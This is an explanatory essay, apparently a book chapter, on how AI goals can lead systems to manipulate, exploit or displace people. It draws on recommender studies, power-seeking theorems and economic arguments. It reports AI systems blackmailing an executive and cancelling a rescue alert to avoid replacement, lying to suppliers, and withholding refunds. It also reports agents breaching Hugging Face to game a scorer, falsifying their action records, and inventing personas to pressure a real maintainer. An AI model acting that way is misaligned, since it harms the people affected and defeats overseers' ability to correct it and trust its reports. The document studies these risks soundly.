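The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but it did so by changing what users wanted. Judged by their original preferences, the items they were choosing had slightly negative value. The recommender with the added terms produced about 30 per cent less engagement but stayed much closer to what users had wanted at first.

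Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewarded manipulation, so the experiment shows that the incentive can produce this behaviour but doesn't measure how often it does. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues found a similar effect in language models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally.

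The evidence from real users is more mixed. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of about 1,250 users of the social network X for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Changing how much partisan hostility people saw shifted their feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 election and found no significant effect on polarisation. Ranking can evidently change people's attitudes, but neither experiment shows that a recommender learned to change them because doing so increased its reward.

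Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the system for predicted clicks rather than actual ones. A separate model would predict what the original user would have clicked on, so changing the user's opinions would not increase the reward. This works only if the predictions exclude changes of opinion caused by earlier posts. The valley's operators could similarly score the AI on the number of complaints that a fixed model predicts from water tests. Talking residents out of complaining would then not improve the AI's score, though the AI could exploit any errors in the model.

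### AI shopkeepers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with help from the AI safety company Andon Labs. Its instructions, quoted in a post of the same name by the programmer Simon Willison, were to make a profit by stocking popular products and to keep its balance from falling below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers through the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves, so the AI relied on people for physical work from the start.

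In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an AI ran a shop whose customers included employees. The shop lost money, but the customers came to no harm. According to the 2025 update on the project's second phase, employees had earlier talked the AI into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The customers controlled the AI that was supposed to manage the shop. A human shopkeeper who wanted only profit would have turned most of them down, so the AI's training to be helpful probably influenced its behaviour more than the goal in its instructions.

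Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending machine, starting with $500. In the first version, published in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. Every model also had runs that went badly wrong, including one in which the AI mistook a daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

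A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 over a simulated year in the second version, where it was told to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance. Andon Labs reported that the model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, lied to suppliers, and agreed on prices with competitors in a version with several machines. The unpaid refund is a clear case of omission, because paying it would have lowered the balance and the goal gave no weight to the customer. The lies to suppliers are a case of control, because they lower costs by changing what the suppliers believe.

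Opus 4.6 had more ruthless instructions, its customers weren't real, and Andon Labs noted signs that the model had detected that it was in a simulation. We therefore can't conclude that greater capability turned AI shopkeepers from pushovers into cheats. But the results show that a model can competently pursue a higher bank balance while treating the people it deals with as costs.

### An executive in the way

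In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment". They gave 16 models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The models almost never did so when nobody threatened to replace them and their goal didn't conflict with the company's.

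Blackmail is a clear example of a control incentive, since the threat helps the model only by changing the executive's decision. The researchers also tested a harsher scenario in which the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some trials. Adding explicit instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal information cut Claude Opus 4's rate of blackmail in the original scenario from 96 to 37 per cent.

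### Beyond the assigned environment

The operators have a boundary in mind for the managed environment. An AI will stay within it only if its goal or training gives it a reason to, or if it lacks the access to leave. In July 2026, agents in two separate tests went outside the intended boundary.

While OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

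Many of these agents had exercises that were impossible to complete, because of an unintended fault, and wanted a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They joined in even though they recognised that this was outside their task. They were trying to get past a check on their methods that, as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never put in place. Some agents even risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group, which is hard to explain if each wanted only its own passing score. (Wijk and colleagues caution that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the transcripts.)

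The other case came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

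In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project. A maintainer (a volunteer or employee who looks after the project) had to approve any changes, so the agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, but the agent treated this person's approval as a step towards completing it. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the deception to the agent's persistent pursuit of the task, and found no evidence that its actions caused harm in the real world.

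Both incidents suggest that knowing whom an AI manages isn't enough to identify everyone it may affect. The AI can also use anyone whose decisions affect whether it achieves its goal.

### Are these tests contrived?

One fair criticism is that most of these situations are artificial. Lynch and colleagues gave the executive both a secret and a plan to replace the model, and left the model few other options. AISI disabled some safety filters and deliberately allowed internet access. In some runs, it also accidentally led agents to believe that they couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and misbehave because the scenario seems to call for it.

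The evidence on playing along is mixed. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of trials when it stated that the scenario was real, and in 7 per cent when it stated that it was in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, attempted no blackmail in Gurnee and colleagues' test, and only rarely did so when they suppressed its signs of suspicion. In both models, suspecting a test seems to have made blackmail rarer. Sonnet 4.5's low rate even with those signs suppressed is also good evidence that training can reduce the problem. AISI can't yet say how far its agents believed that they were in a fictional scenario.

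We therefore can't use the rates in these studies to estimate how often an AI manager would mistreat people in ordinary use, and Project Vend, which involved real customers and money, is reassuring on that point. But no researcher had scripted the incidents in July to tempt a model into misbehaving, and although the exercises were artificial, the company and the maintainer were real. Impossible tasks can also arise outside laboratories. In a severe drought, the valley's operators might order the AI to supply every household from a reservoir that doesn't hold enough water. And in some of AISI's runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

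### Limits on task, time and effect

Perhaps operators could accept an imperfect goal and limit how far the AI pursues it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that several researchers have proposed restricting how hard a system optimises. In the shared-budget example, an AI that stopped at five units of water would do no harm, even though its goal didn't mention welfare.

Giving the AI a narrow task helps less than one might expect, since the agents in both incidents went outside their narrow tasks to complete them. Limiting the task works only if the limit also covers the means the AI can use. Short time horizons help somewhat, because an AI that has to finish by tonight has little use for a plan to change the residents' minds over several years. But Carroll and colleagues' recommender optimized for immediate engagement still shifted users' preferences, though less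 than the long-term one did. Some manipulation also works quickly, such as a false warning about the water supply, which takes effect within an hour.

Limiting what an AI may change is the most direct way to address a goal that omits things people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, and its goal correctly reflects the value of the rest, then any gain in its score is a real gain. Suppose the goal omits welfare, and the AI starts with one unit spent on water, five on welfare and four unspent. If it has to leave welfare unchanged, it will put the four spare units into water and reach the ideal split of five units each. But if it starts with one unit on water and nine on welfare, the same rule prevents it from doing anything, although moving four units from welfare to water would help everyone.

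The greater difficulty is specifying what the AI should leave alone. If operators could list everything people care about, they could have put it in the goal. A rule against changing people can also lead the AI to stop them from changing on their own. Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody wants a recommender that actively works to keep users' preferences as they are. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, a penalty for changes in people's opinions gives the AI an incentive to control those opinions.

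Operators could instead keep revising the goal. With one unit of water and nine of welfare, another unit of water is worth 0.41 and a unit of welfare only 0.17, so they should tell the AI to increase water. Once there are five units of each, they should tell it to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions can guarantee steady improvement if the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people review its goal. If it can waste resources, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. Combining revision with a limit on side effects can, in theory, lead to the best outcome.

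These guarantees also hold only if the AI doesn't interfere with the people who revise its goal. In the Hugging Face incident, agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. If records are falsified, reviewers may miss behaviour they need to correct. Tighter security would have prevented some of this, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

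Speed may be the hardest condition to meet. If the valley's AI can move nine units of resources between reviews, it will go past the even split and leave welfare at zero before anyone notices. AISI's staff stopped all the runs within an hour of their first alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July.

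## Whether an AI indifferent to people would take the resources they live on

In the shared-budget example, the residents lost out because their welfare and the AI's goal drew on the same ten units. An AI whose goal had nothing to do with the valley, such as calculating pi or proving a theorem, might seem less dangerous because it would have no apparent reason to want the reservoir, the fields or anything else people live on.

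Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this objection in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Every computation runs on a machine, and machines need metal, electricity and cooling. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI to people, who have no instinctive interest in what lies a hundred metres underground but dig giant pit mines because they want things made of metal. People also make a great deal of silage, a fermented grass they don't eat themselves, to feed the cattle they raise for food.

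The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recount this earlier example in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016).

These examples show that a digital goal can require physical resources, but the amount depends on the goal. A program that has to check one short proof can finish on a laptop, whereas one that calculates as many digits of pi as possible can always use more computers. Even with pit mines, people have dug up very little of what lies a hundred metres down, because most of it isn't worth the cost of digging. Whether an AI would take a resource therefore depends on how much the resource would help with its goal and how hard it would be to get.

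### A universe of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model of this choice. They divide the universe into n regions. At each step, the agent shares out its stock of resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The action changes the region's state, and it may use up resources or produce new ones. Anything that makes more actions available can count as a resource, including energy, matter and the technology for turning ore into metal. When the agent stops, its utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states:

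$$U(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i(s_i)$$

The agent follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total, and indifference to region i means that Uᵢ is constant.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources it used, and at least one action brings in something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind investments that eventually return what was put into them, such as solar panels. But the definition doesn't allow a loss at one step to be made up at a later one, so strictly, a panel qualifies only if a single step is long enough for it to generate as much energy as went into making it. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it needs only resources that the plan leaves spare.

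They prove three theorems about when an agent will take new resources from a region i:

1. If the agent is indifferent to i, and i offers a cheap lunch compatible with an optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan involves taking resources from i.
2. Let u be the highest utility the agent can achieve in the other regions without resources from i. Let b be a plan for those other regions that needs resources from i, and suppose a compatible cheap lunch supplies them. If the agent is indifferent to i and U(b) > u, then every optimal plan involves taking resources from i.
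3. If the agent does care about i, but its utility there can vary by at most Δᵢ, then the conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds as long as U(b) > u + Δᵢ.

Theorem 1 means only that an indifferent agent has nothing to lose by taking the resources. Theorem 2 is stronger, and its proof is short. Because the agent is indifferent to i, that region contributes the same constant, c, whatever happens there. If the agent takes the cheap lunch and uses it to carry out b, its total is U(b) + c. If it takes nothing from i, it can achieve at most u elsewhere, so

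$$U(b)+c\;>\;u+c\;\ge\;U(\text{any plan that takes nothing from }i)$$

Therefore, no plan that takes nothing from region i can be optimal. For Theorem 3, the agent can lose at most Δᵢ in region i, and it gains more than that elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems don't fully support their conclusion that intelligent agents will tend to seize all available resources. An agent satisfies the conclusion of Theorem 2 if it gains anything from the region, so one solar panel on an empty moor would be enough. The same reasoning applies to a second panel and a third, but only while each one is useful and returns more resources than it takes to build. The theorems don't determine how much the agent will leave for anyone who lives in the region.

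### Eight bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a "Bit Universe" to show how an agent might strip a whole region of its resources. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. At the end, it counts the 1s in each region and multiplies each count by the region's weight.

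Suppose there are two regions and the agent starts with no energy. Region a has four 0s, each worth 1 to the agent if it becomes a 1. People live in region h, which has four 1s, each worth k to the agent. If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn two of a's bits to get the energy to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns all of h, it has enough energy to turn all four of a's bits into 1s.

| Bits of h burned | 1s in a | 1s left in h | Utility | With k = 0 | With k = 0.4 | With k = 0.6 |
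|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 + 4k | 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 2k | 3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An indifferent agent, with k = 0, burns everything in h. The agent spares h only if k is greater than 0.5. The threshold is 0.5 rather than 1 because the agent must burn two of h's bits to get one more 1 in a. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. Here u is 2, U(b) is 4 and Δ is 4k, so the theorem applies when 4 > 2 + 4k, or k < 0.5.

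In this small universe, an agent can care about h and still destroy it. With k = 0.4, it prefers a 1 in h to an X, but it values the energy more.

### Caring about the wrong thing

A large weight on h protects its residents only if the agent values the region as they do. Suppose h also starts with four 0s, and its residents like it that way. The agent now has eight 0s and must burn four to turn the other four into 1s. If k is less than 1, it burns all of h. If k is more than 1, it burns all of a and turns every bit in h into a 1. In both cases, h loses all the 0s its residents liked.

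Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent that gives any positive weight to region h will leave at most one 0 there. Similarly, an AI might value the valley above anywhere else on Earth because it is ideal for deep reservoirs, and value it most with the town under water.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the model gives no reason to expect a low weight on the human region. Designers choose the weights, and he thinks they could easily make that one large, so that the agent would move resources into h. He is right that the theorems don't show that designers will fail. But designers also have to attach the weight to the right feature of the region, which is harder than choosing a large number. The earlier example of residents and customer accounts shows how an AI can learn to serve something that merely accompanies people.

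### How the real world differs

The agent in the model will take a resource for the slightest improvement in its total. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon suggested an agent that instead accepts any plan that is good enough. An agent satisfied with two 1s in region a could either leave h alone or burn it, because both plans are good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that such an agent might meet its target by building another powerful agent to pursue it.

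A goal that extra resources can't advance is more reassuring. Once the valley's AI has enough power to keep the reservoir between its two marks, no plan does better than u, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply. But the model leaves out chance. A real AI could never be certain of success, and a spare generator might always make failure slightly less likely. Real systems also can't compare every possible plan, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model doesn't show which plans an agent with limited reasoning would find.

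The model's regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources, but real places also affect one another in other ways. Smoke or waste heat from an AI's power stations could ruin a town's land even if the AI took nothing from the town. Shared surroundings can also give an AI a reason for restraint, since poisoning a river might foul the water that cools its processors.

Real resources also take time and effort to collect. *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares directed at the time, describes agents that take resources from regions they are indifferent to when the resources are useful enough to justify the time and effort of extracting them. The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an AI able to mine the asteroids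 could still take the Earth's resources if those were also worth the effort.

By one estimate, a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it contains about 10⁸ joules on average. On these rough figures, everything alive on a patch of ground holds about ten days' worth of its sunlight. An AI that needed energy for many years would therefore value the land more than anything living on it. If it covered a town's fields with solar panels, the townspeople could starve even though the AI had no use for them and no wish to harm them.

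The model also has only one agent, so nobody in region h can fight back. Real residents could cut a cable or go to court, which might make resources much harder to take from a town than from an empty moor. Two earlier critics, Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, argued that cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal, so intelligent machines would tend to behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may be an AI's easiest way to get resources from people, but only while the AI isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. In their model, an AI would rearrange the human region if it could get far more that way and people couldn't prevent it.

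### From useful to catastrophic

Even if resources would help an AI, it may not try to get them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as money or power, would help agents with a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
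- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Many people who want more money don't want to rule the world. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that the AI's other concerns wouldn't hold it back in the same way.

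Thorstad finds Theorems 1 and 2 plausible but unsurprising. He cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning, and an AI that cared nothing for people would presumably treat people no better. This is a fair criticism of the general case for AI risk, which has to cover AIs that care about people to some extent. But he concedes the main point about an AI that is completely indifferent to them. It is still disputed whether anyone will build such an AI, and whether it would be powerful enough for the theorems to matter.

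Thorstad's objections have more force against Theorem 3, which covers agents with some concern for people. He points out that slight misalignment isn't enough for a catastrophe. An AI that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous. To be dangerous, an AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some other goal so much that achievable progress on it outweighed even a serious concern for people. He calls the second possibility "rapid swamping". In terms of Theorem 3, Δᵢ might be large, but U(b) − u would be larger still. This could happen if the AI's concern for people had an upper limit while its other goal had none.

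Thorstad thinks designers have several ways to prevent such trade-offs. They could cap the AI's utility function, make the AI averse to risk, or forbid certain acts altogether. They could also have the AI estimate γ, the probability that people would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ.

In the first Bit Universe example with k = 0, suppose γ is 0.05 for burning h and 1 for sparing it. Burning is worth 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 and sparing is worth 2, so the agent spares h without caring about it. But if burning h were worth 100, multiplying by γ would still leave 5, and the agent would burn it. Thorstad also suggests ignoring any act for which γ is too low, which would work no matter how large the gain. Both versions require the AI to predict human judgements well, including judgements about acts unlike any people have considered. If γ depends on what people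 will think after the AI has had a chance to persuade them, the AI also has an incentive to change their minds.

Thorstad expects good predictions, since language models already understand a lot about morality. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise an immoral plan when someone described it, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent will do during a long task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were going beyond their task and continued anyway.

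### Counting sheep

Other theorems are meant to predict what an AI will do from the number of options it has. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain environments, most ways of assigning rewards to states favour keeping options open. Suppose an AI can end up in any of three states if it stays on, but in only one if it shuts down. If each of the four states is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer to stay on three times out of four. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that look far enough ahead would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

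Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the AI can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states, the same calculation gives a probability of 100/103, or about 97 per cent, that the AI's favourite state is there. Engineers could then make an AI safe just by telling it about Dreamland. If this seems absurd because a sensible AI would see little difference between the sheep-counting states, then the number of states is not a good guide to what an AI would want.

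He also doubts that an agent's values are like a random draw. When he meets an old lady who wants to cross the road, he could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values among those four acts would make him a criminal, but his upbringing made it likely that he would be willing to help. Training could do the same for an AI. The counting theorems don't account for training, so they can't show how often training will fail.

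The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has also examined what follows if we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds a bias towards only a few things, such as keeping options open, keeping one's present goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with. Taking resources can also close off options. In the Bit Universe, for example, a burned bit can never become a 0 or a 1 again. An agent that tends to keep its options open therefore won't necessarily seize whatever is available.

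### When power is worth having

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more limited version of the claim that AIs will seek power. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can choose between, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One position gives the agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and some extra ones. He proves that an agent whose goals we don't know is more likely to choose the more powerful of two such positions.

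He also proves a stronger result. If the better position expands the agent's choices in every direction, then any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Extra money, energy or computing power could have this effect if it helped with every possible goal. Neither result relies on counting states, so Dreamland doesn't refute them.

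Gallow warns that such results can become trivial. If "power" means being able to pursue one's ends without any drawback, it is valuable by definition. Tarsney replies that simple results can still be informative, although he admits that real choices rarely fit them, because most actions create some options and remove others. An AI that seizes a town's water gains water but loses the town's cooperation, so neither seizing the water nor leaving it gives the AI every option the other choice would.

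No general ranking of power can settle all such cases. Suppose an agent facing four possible outcomes has to choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table gives the highest expected utility for two kinds of agent.

| Agent's utilities | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome likelier |
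|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please chooses the first ability, and the one hard to please chooses the second. We can't predict which ability an agent would want without knowing something about its goals.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most such agents would want it unless they had to give up a great deal to get it or already expected to do well without it. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about an AI with a good chance of controlling almost everything than about an AI surrounded by rivals of similar strength. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach much the same conclusion about trade with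 a different argument.

An AI that seeks power doesn't necessarily have to take it from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so eager to please that they would give in to anyone else's choice. Each of them therefore has complete power over the toppings. Similarly, a wind farm on an empty ridge could give an AI in the valley more energy without reducing the nearby town's supply. In a drought, however, using water to cool the AI's processors would leave the town with less to drink.

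### More than one value

The agents discussed so far each have one fixed utility function. Heylighen argues that assuming this is the main mistake in stories about AIs that turn the world into paperclips. Evolution gave organisms many partly independent values, which respond to different situations and often conflict. A hungry person eats without restraint, then thinks about losing weight once the hunger has passed. If a twig cracks while an animal is approaching food, fear takes over. Because each value limits the others, organisms rarely pursue extreme plans. Heylighen thinks an AI needs a similar variety of values to cope with an unpredictable world, and that forcing it to maximise one quantity would make it less intelligent.

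Heylighen may well be right that the most capable AIs will have many values, but this would protect people only if some of those values favoured them. An AI could balance a love of prime numbers against a taste for symmetry and a dislike of waste, and still be indifferent to people. Humans have all the variety of values that Heylighen describes, yet they have drained marshes and cleared forests with little thought for what lived there.

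Heylighen also argues that broad instrumental goals are impossible to achieve. An AI that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, tree roots, nesting birds and endless other obstacles, along with every way of dealing with each. But an agent doesn't need a complete list of possible problems to prepare for them. A household keeps savings because it can't predict whether the roof or the car will fail next. Uncertainty often makes general-purpose resources more useful, and Theorem 2 requires only that one such resource be worth taking.

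His argument about language models is more persuasive. They choose intermediate steps that seem plausible given human writing, so a model asked to design a highly productive paperclip factory wouldn't suggest using human flesh as a raw material, even if the technology existed. This is a good reason to doubt the most grotesque scenarios. But an AI could take the resources people live on by more ordinary means, such as buying up the water rights upstream of a town. Human writing contains many business plans, and that proposal would look normal in one.

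## What people would be worth to such an AI

How an indifferent AI treats people depends on what it could get from them. An AI that bought the water rights upstream of a town might have no use for the townspeople. Another, equally indifferent, might need them to repair its pumps, and so make sure they had plenty to drink. "Treating people as resources" can mean several things.

### Fuel, hands, records and obstacles

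| People as | What the AI gains | Conduct this favours | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter and energy | Their atoms and the energy in their bodies | Taking them apart | Running out of people |
| Labour | Work that machines do worse or at greater cost | Keeping them healthy enough to work | Cheaper machines |
| Information | What they know and how they behave | Questioning them, or watching them undisturbed | A good enough record |
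| Obstacles | Only an end to their interference | Persuading, confining or killing them | A position they can't threaten |

People would make poor fuel. An adult's fat and protein hold roughly as much energy as twenty litres of petrol, which costs less than many people earn in a day. An AI that could use someone's labour for even a week would probably gain more from that labour than from burning them.

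People may be in more danger as obstacles to an AI than as resources for it. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that it might be easier for an AI to kill them than to monitor them all. One commenter doubts that killing would be easier, because several AI guards per person would use few resources compared with feeding that person.

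Suppose everyone in the valley disappeared overnight. An AI that relied on their labour would soon have trouble with its pumps, while one that saw them only as obstacles would be better off. An AI that valued the people themselves would be worse off even if its pumps kept working.

Immanuel Kant argued in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we must treat people always as ends and never merely as means, a principle known as the formula of humanity. The word "merely" matters because people use one another constantly, often without doing wrong. A resident whom the AI pays to clear branches from the intake screens isn't treated merely as a means, because the resident knows what the job is for and can turn it down. Kant's example of wrongful use is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to. The lender can't agree to this plan, because it works only if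 he doesn't know about it. The residents who filled their baths because of the AI's false warning couldn't agree to its plan either.

Kant also describes a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price because honesty is good for business. An indifferent AI could at best be like him, treating people fairly only while it had nothing to gain by cheating them. Kant's formula of humanity also requires treating people as ends, so an AI that floods a town it has no use for violates the formula even though it doesn't use the residents as a means.

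### Cheap hands that repair themselves

The agents in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems never break down. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, objects that a real AI would, and that it might be gentle with people because they can maintain it. Chips fail, power stations need fuel, and an AI that misjudged what it depended on could destroy itself by accident. People, who already do this maintenance, use about 90 watts each, heal and reproduce, and the same person can unplug a fibre-optic cable or debug a neural network.

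In the comments, Donald Hobson replied that people are less efficient than they look. He estimated that plants, which people need for food, use sunlight about a tenth as well as solar panels do. People also take a long time to train and cause trouble if the AI treats them badly. His best point is that robots wouldn't have to match people at first. If they were reliable but took ten times as long, a patient AI could still use them to build better ones. Richard Ngo thought Neyer's argument counted against killing everyone suddenly, but not against gradually automating their work. He added that many rulers have obtained cheap labour by enslaving people.

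Neyer, who had worked on data-centre reliability at Google, wrote that it was very hard to make a robot re-seat an optical cable reliably. Robots have improved since 2022, but AI still depends on people for most physical work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, most of them doing repetitive jobs in places designed for them. The Japanese company Fanuc has a plant where robots build other robots, unattended for up to 30 days, but people still supply the plant and fix what breaks. Amazon has struggled to restart its drone-damaged data centres in the Gulf even with human engineers, though the conflict must have made repairs harder.

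People could remain indispensable until automation is almost complete. If making a chip takes a hundred kinds of work and robots can do ninety-nine, an AI that needs chips still needs people for the last one. Their value to the AI could fall suddenly when robots learn to do that too.

### Comparative advantage

Even an AI whose machines did everything better than people might gain by employing them, because of comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Suppose the valley's AI has a machine that can either repair pumps or grow food, and a resident can do the same jobs, but much more slowly.

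| | Repairs in an hour | Or meals in an hour | Meals given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Resident | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the time a repair takes, the resident could grow half a meal and the machine could grow five, so both sides gain if she trades a repair for any number of meals in between. At three meals per repair, she gets six meals for an hour of repairs instead of growing one. The AI doesn't eat, but it saves 2.4 minutes of machine time, because its machine can grow six meals in 3.6 minutes and would need six minutes to do her two repairs.

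The argument from comparative advantage requires the AI's time to be scarce. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* responds to a version in which a constraint such as chip manufacturing limits the number of AIs. It accepts that comparative advantage applies to today's economy but objects to extending it to a world where AIs are better than people at everything.

Even where the principle does apply, it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. The AI will never pay more for a repair than it would give up by having its own machine do it. Suppose a better machine can do 1,000 repairs in an hour but can still grow only 100 meals in that time. Each repair the machine does now means growing a tenth of a meal less, so the AI will pay at most 0.2 meals for an hour of the resident's work, or two meals for a ten-hour day. If she needs three meals a day and has no other source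 of food, she will starve while fully employed, even though both sides gain from the trade.

She could refuse this wage if she had a plot of her own where she could grow three meals in three hours. But comparative advantage doesn't stop the AI from taking the plot. At the original rate, ten hours of her work saved the AI 24 minutes of machine time. If solar panels on her plot could power an extra hour of machine time a day, the AI would gain more from the land than from her work. It could also take the land and go on employing her, probably for less, since she could no longer grow her own food.

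Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers how a technology that could replace human workers in every task could endanger wages. *AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful and expects people to specialise and trade with AIs, but agrees with a commenter that comparative advantage guarantees him work but not enough to eat. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

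*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that full automation will make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also have income from investments. That income depends on the AI respecting property, since shares in a power station are worth nothing if the AI can take it.

### Why people don't trade with ants

We don't trade with ants, and people who expect a powerful AI to take what it wants often cite this. Grace (2023) thinks they misunderstand the reason. Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or checking them for leaks. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, Grace guesses that a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35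 an hour.

We can't take most of these services by force, since killing the ants would get us only their dirt and a few mouthfuls of food. We can't buy them either, because we have no way to tell ants what we want or what we would give in return. An AI could tell us these things, so even people with no useful skills could agree to move out of its way, which might take the AI fewer resources than killing them.

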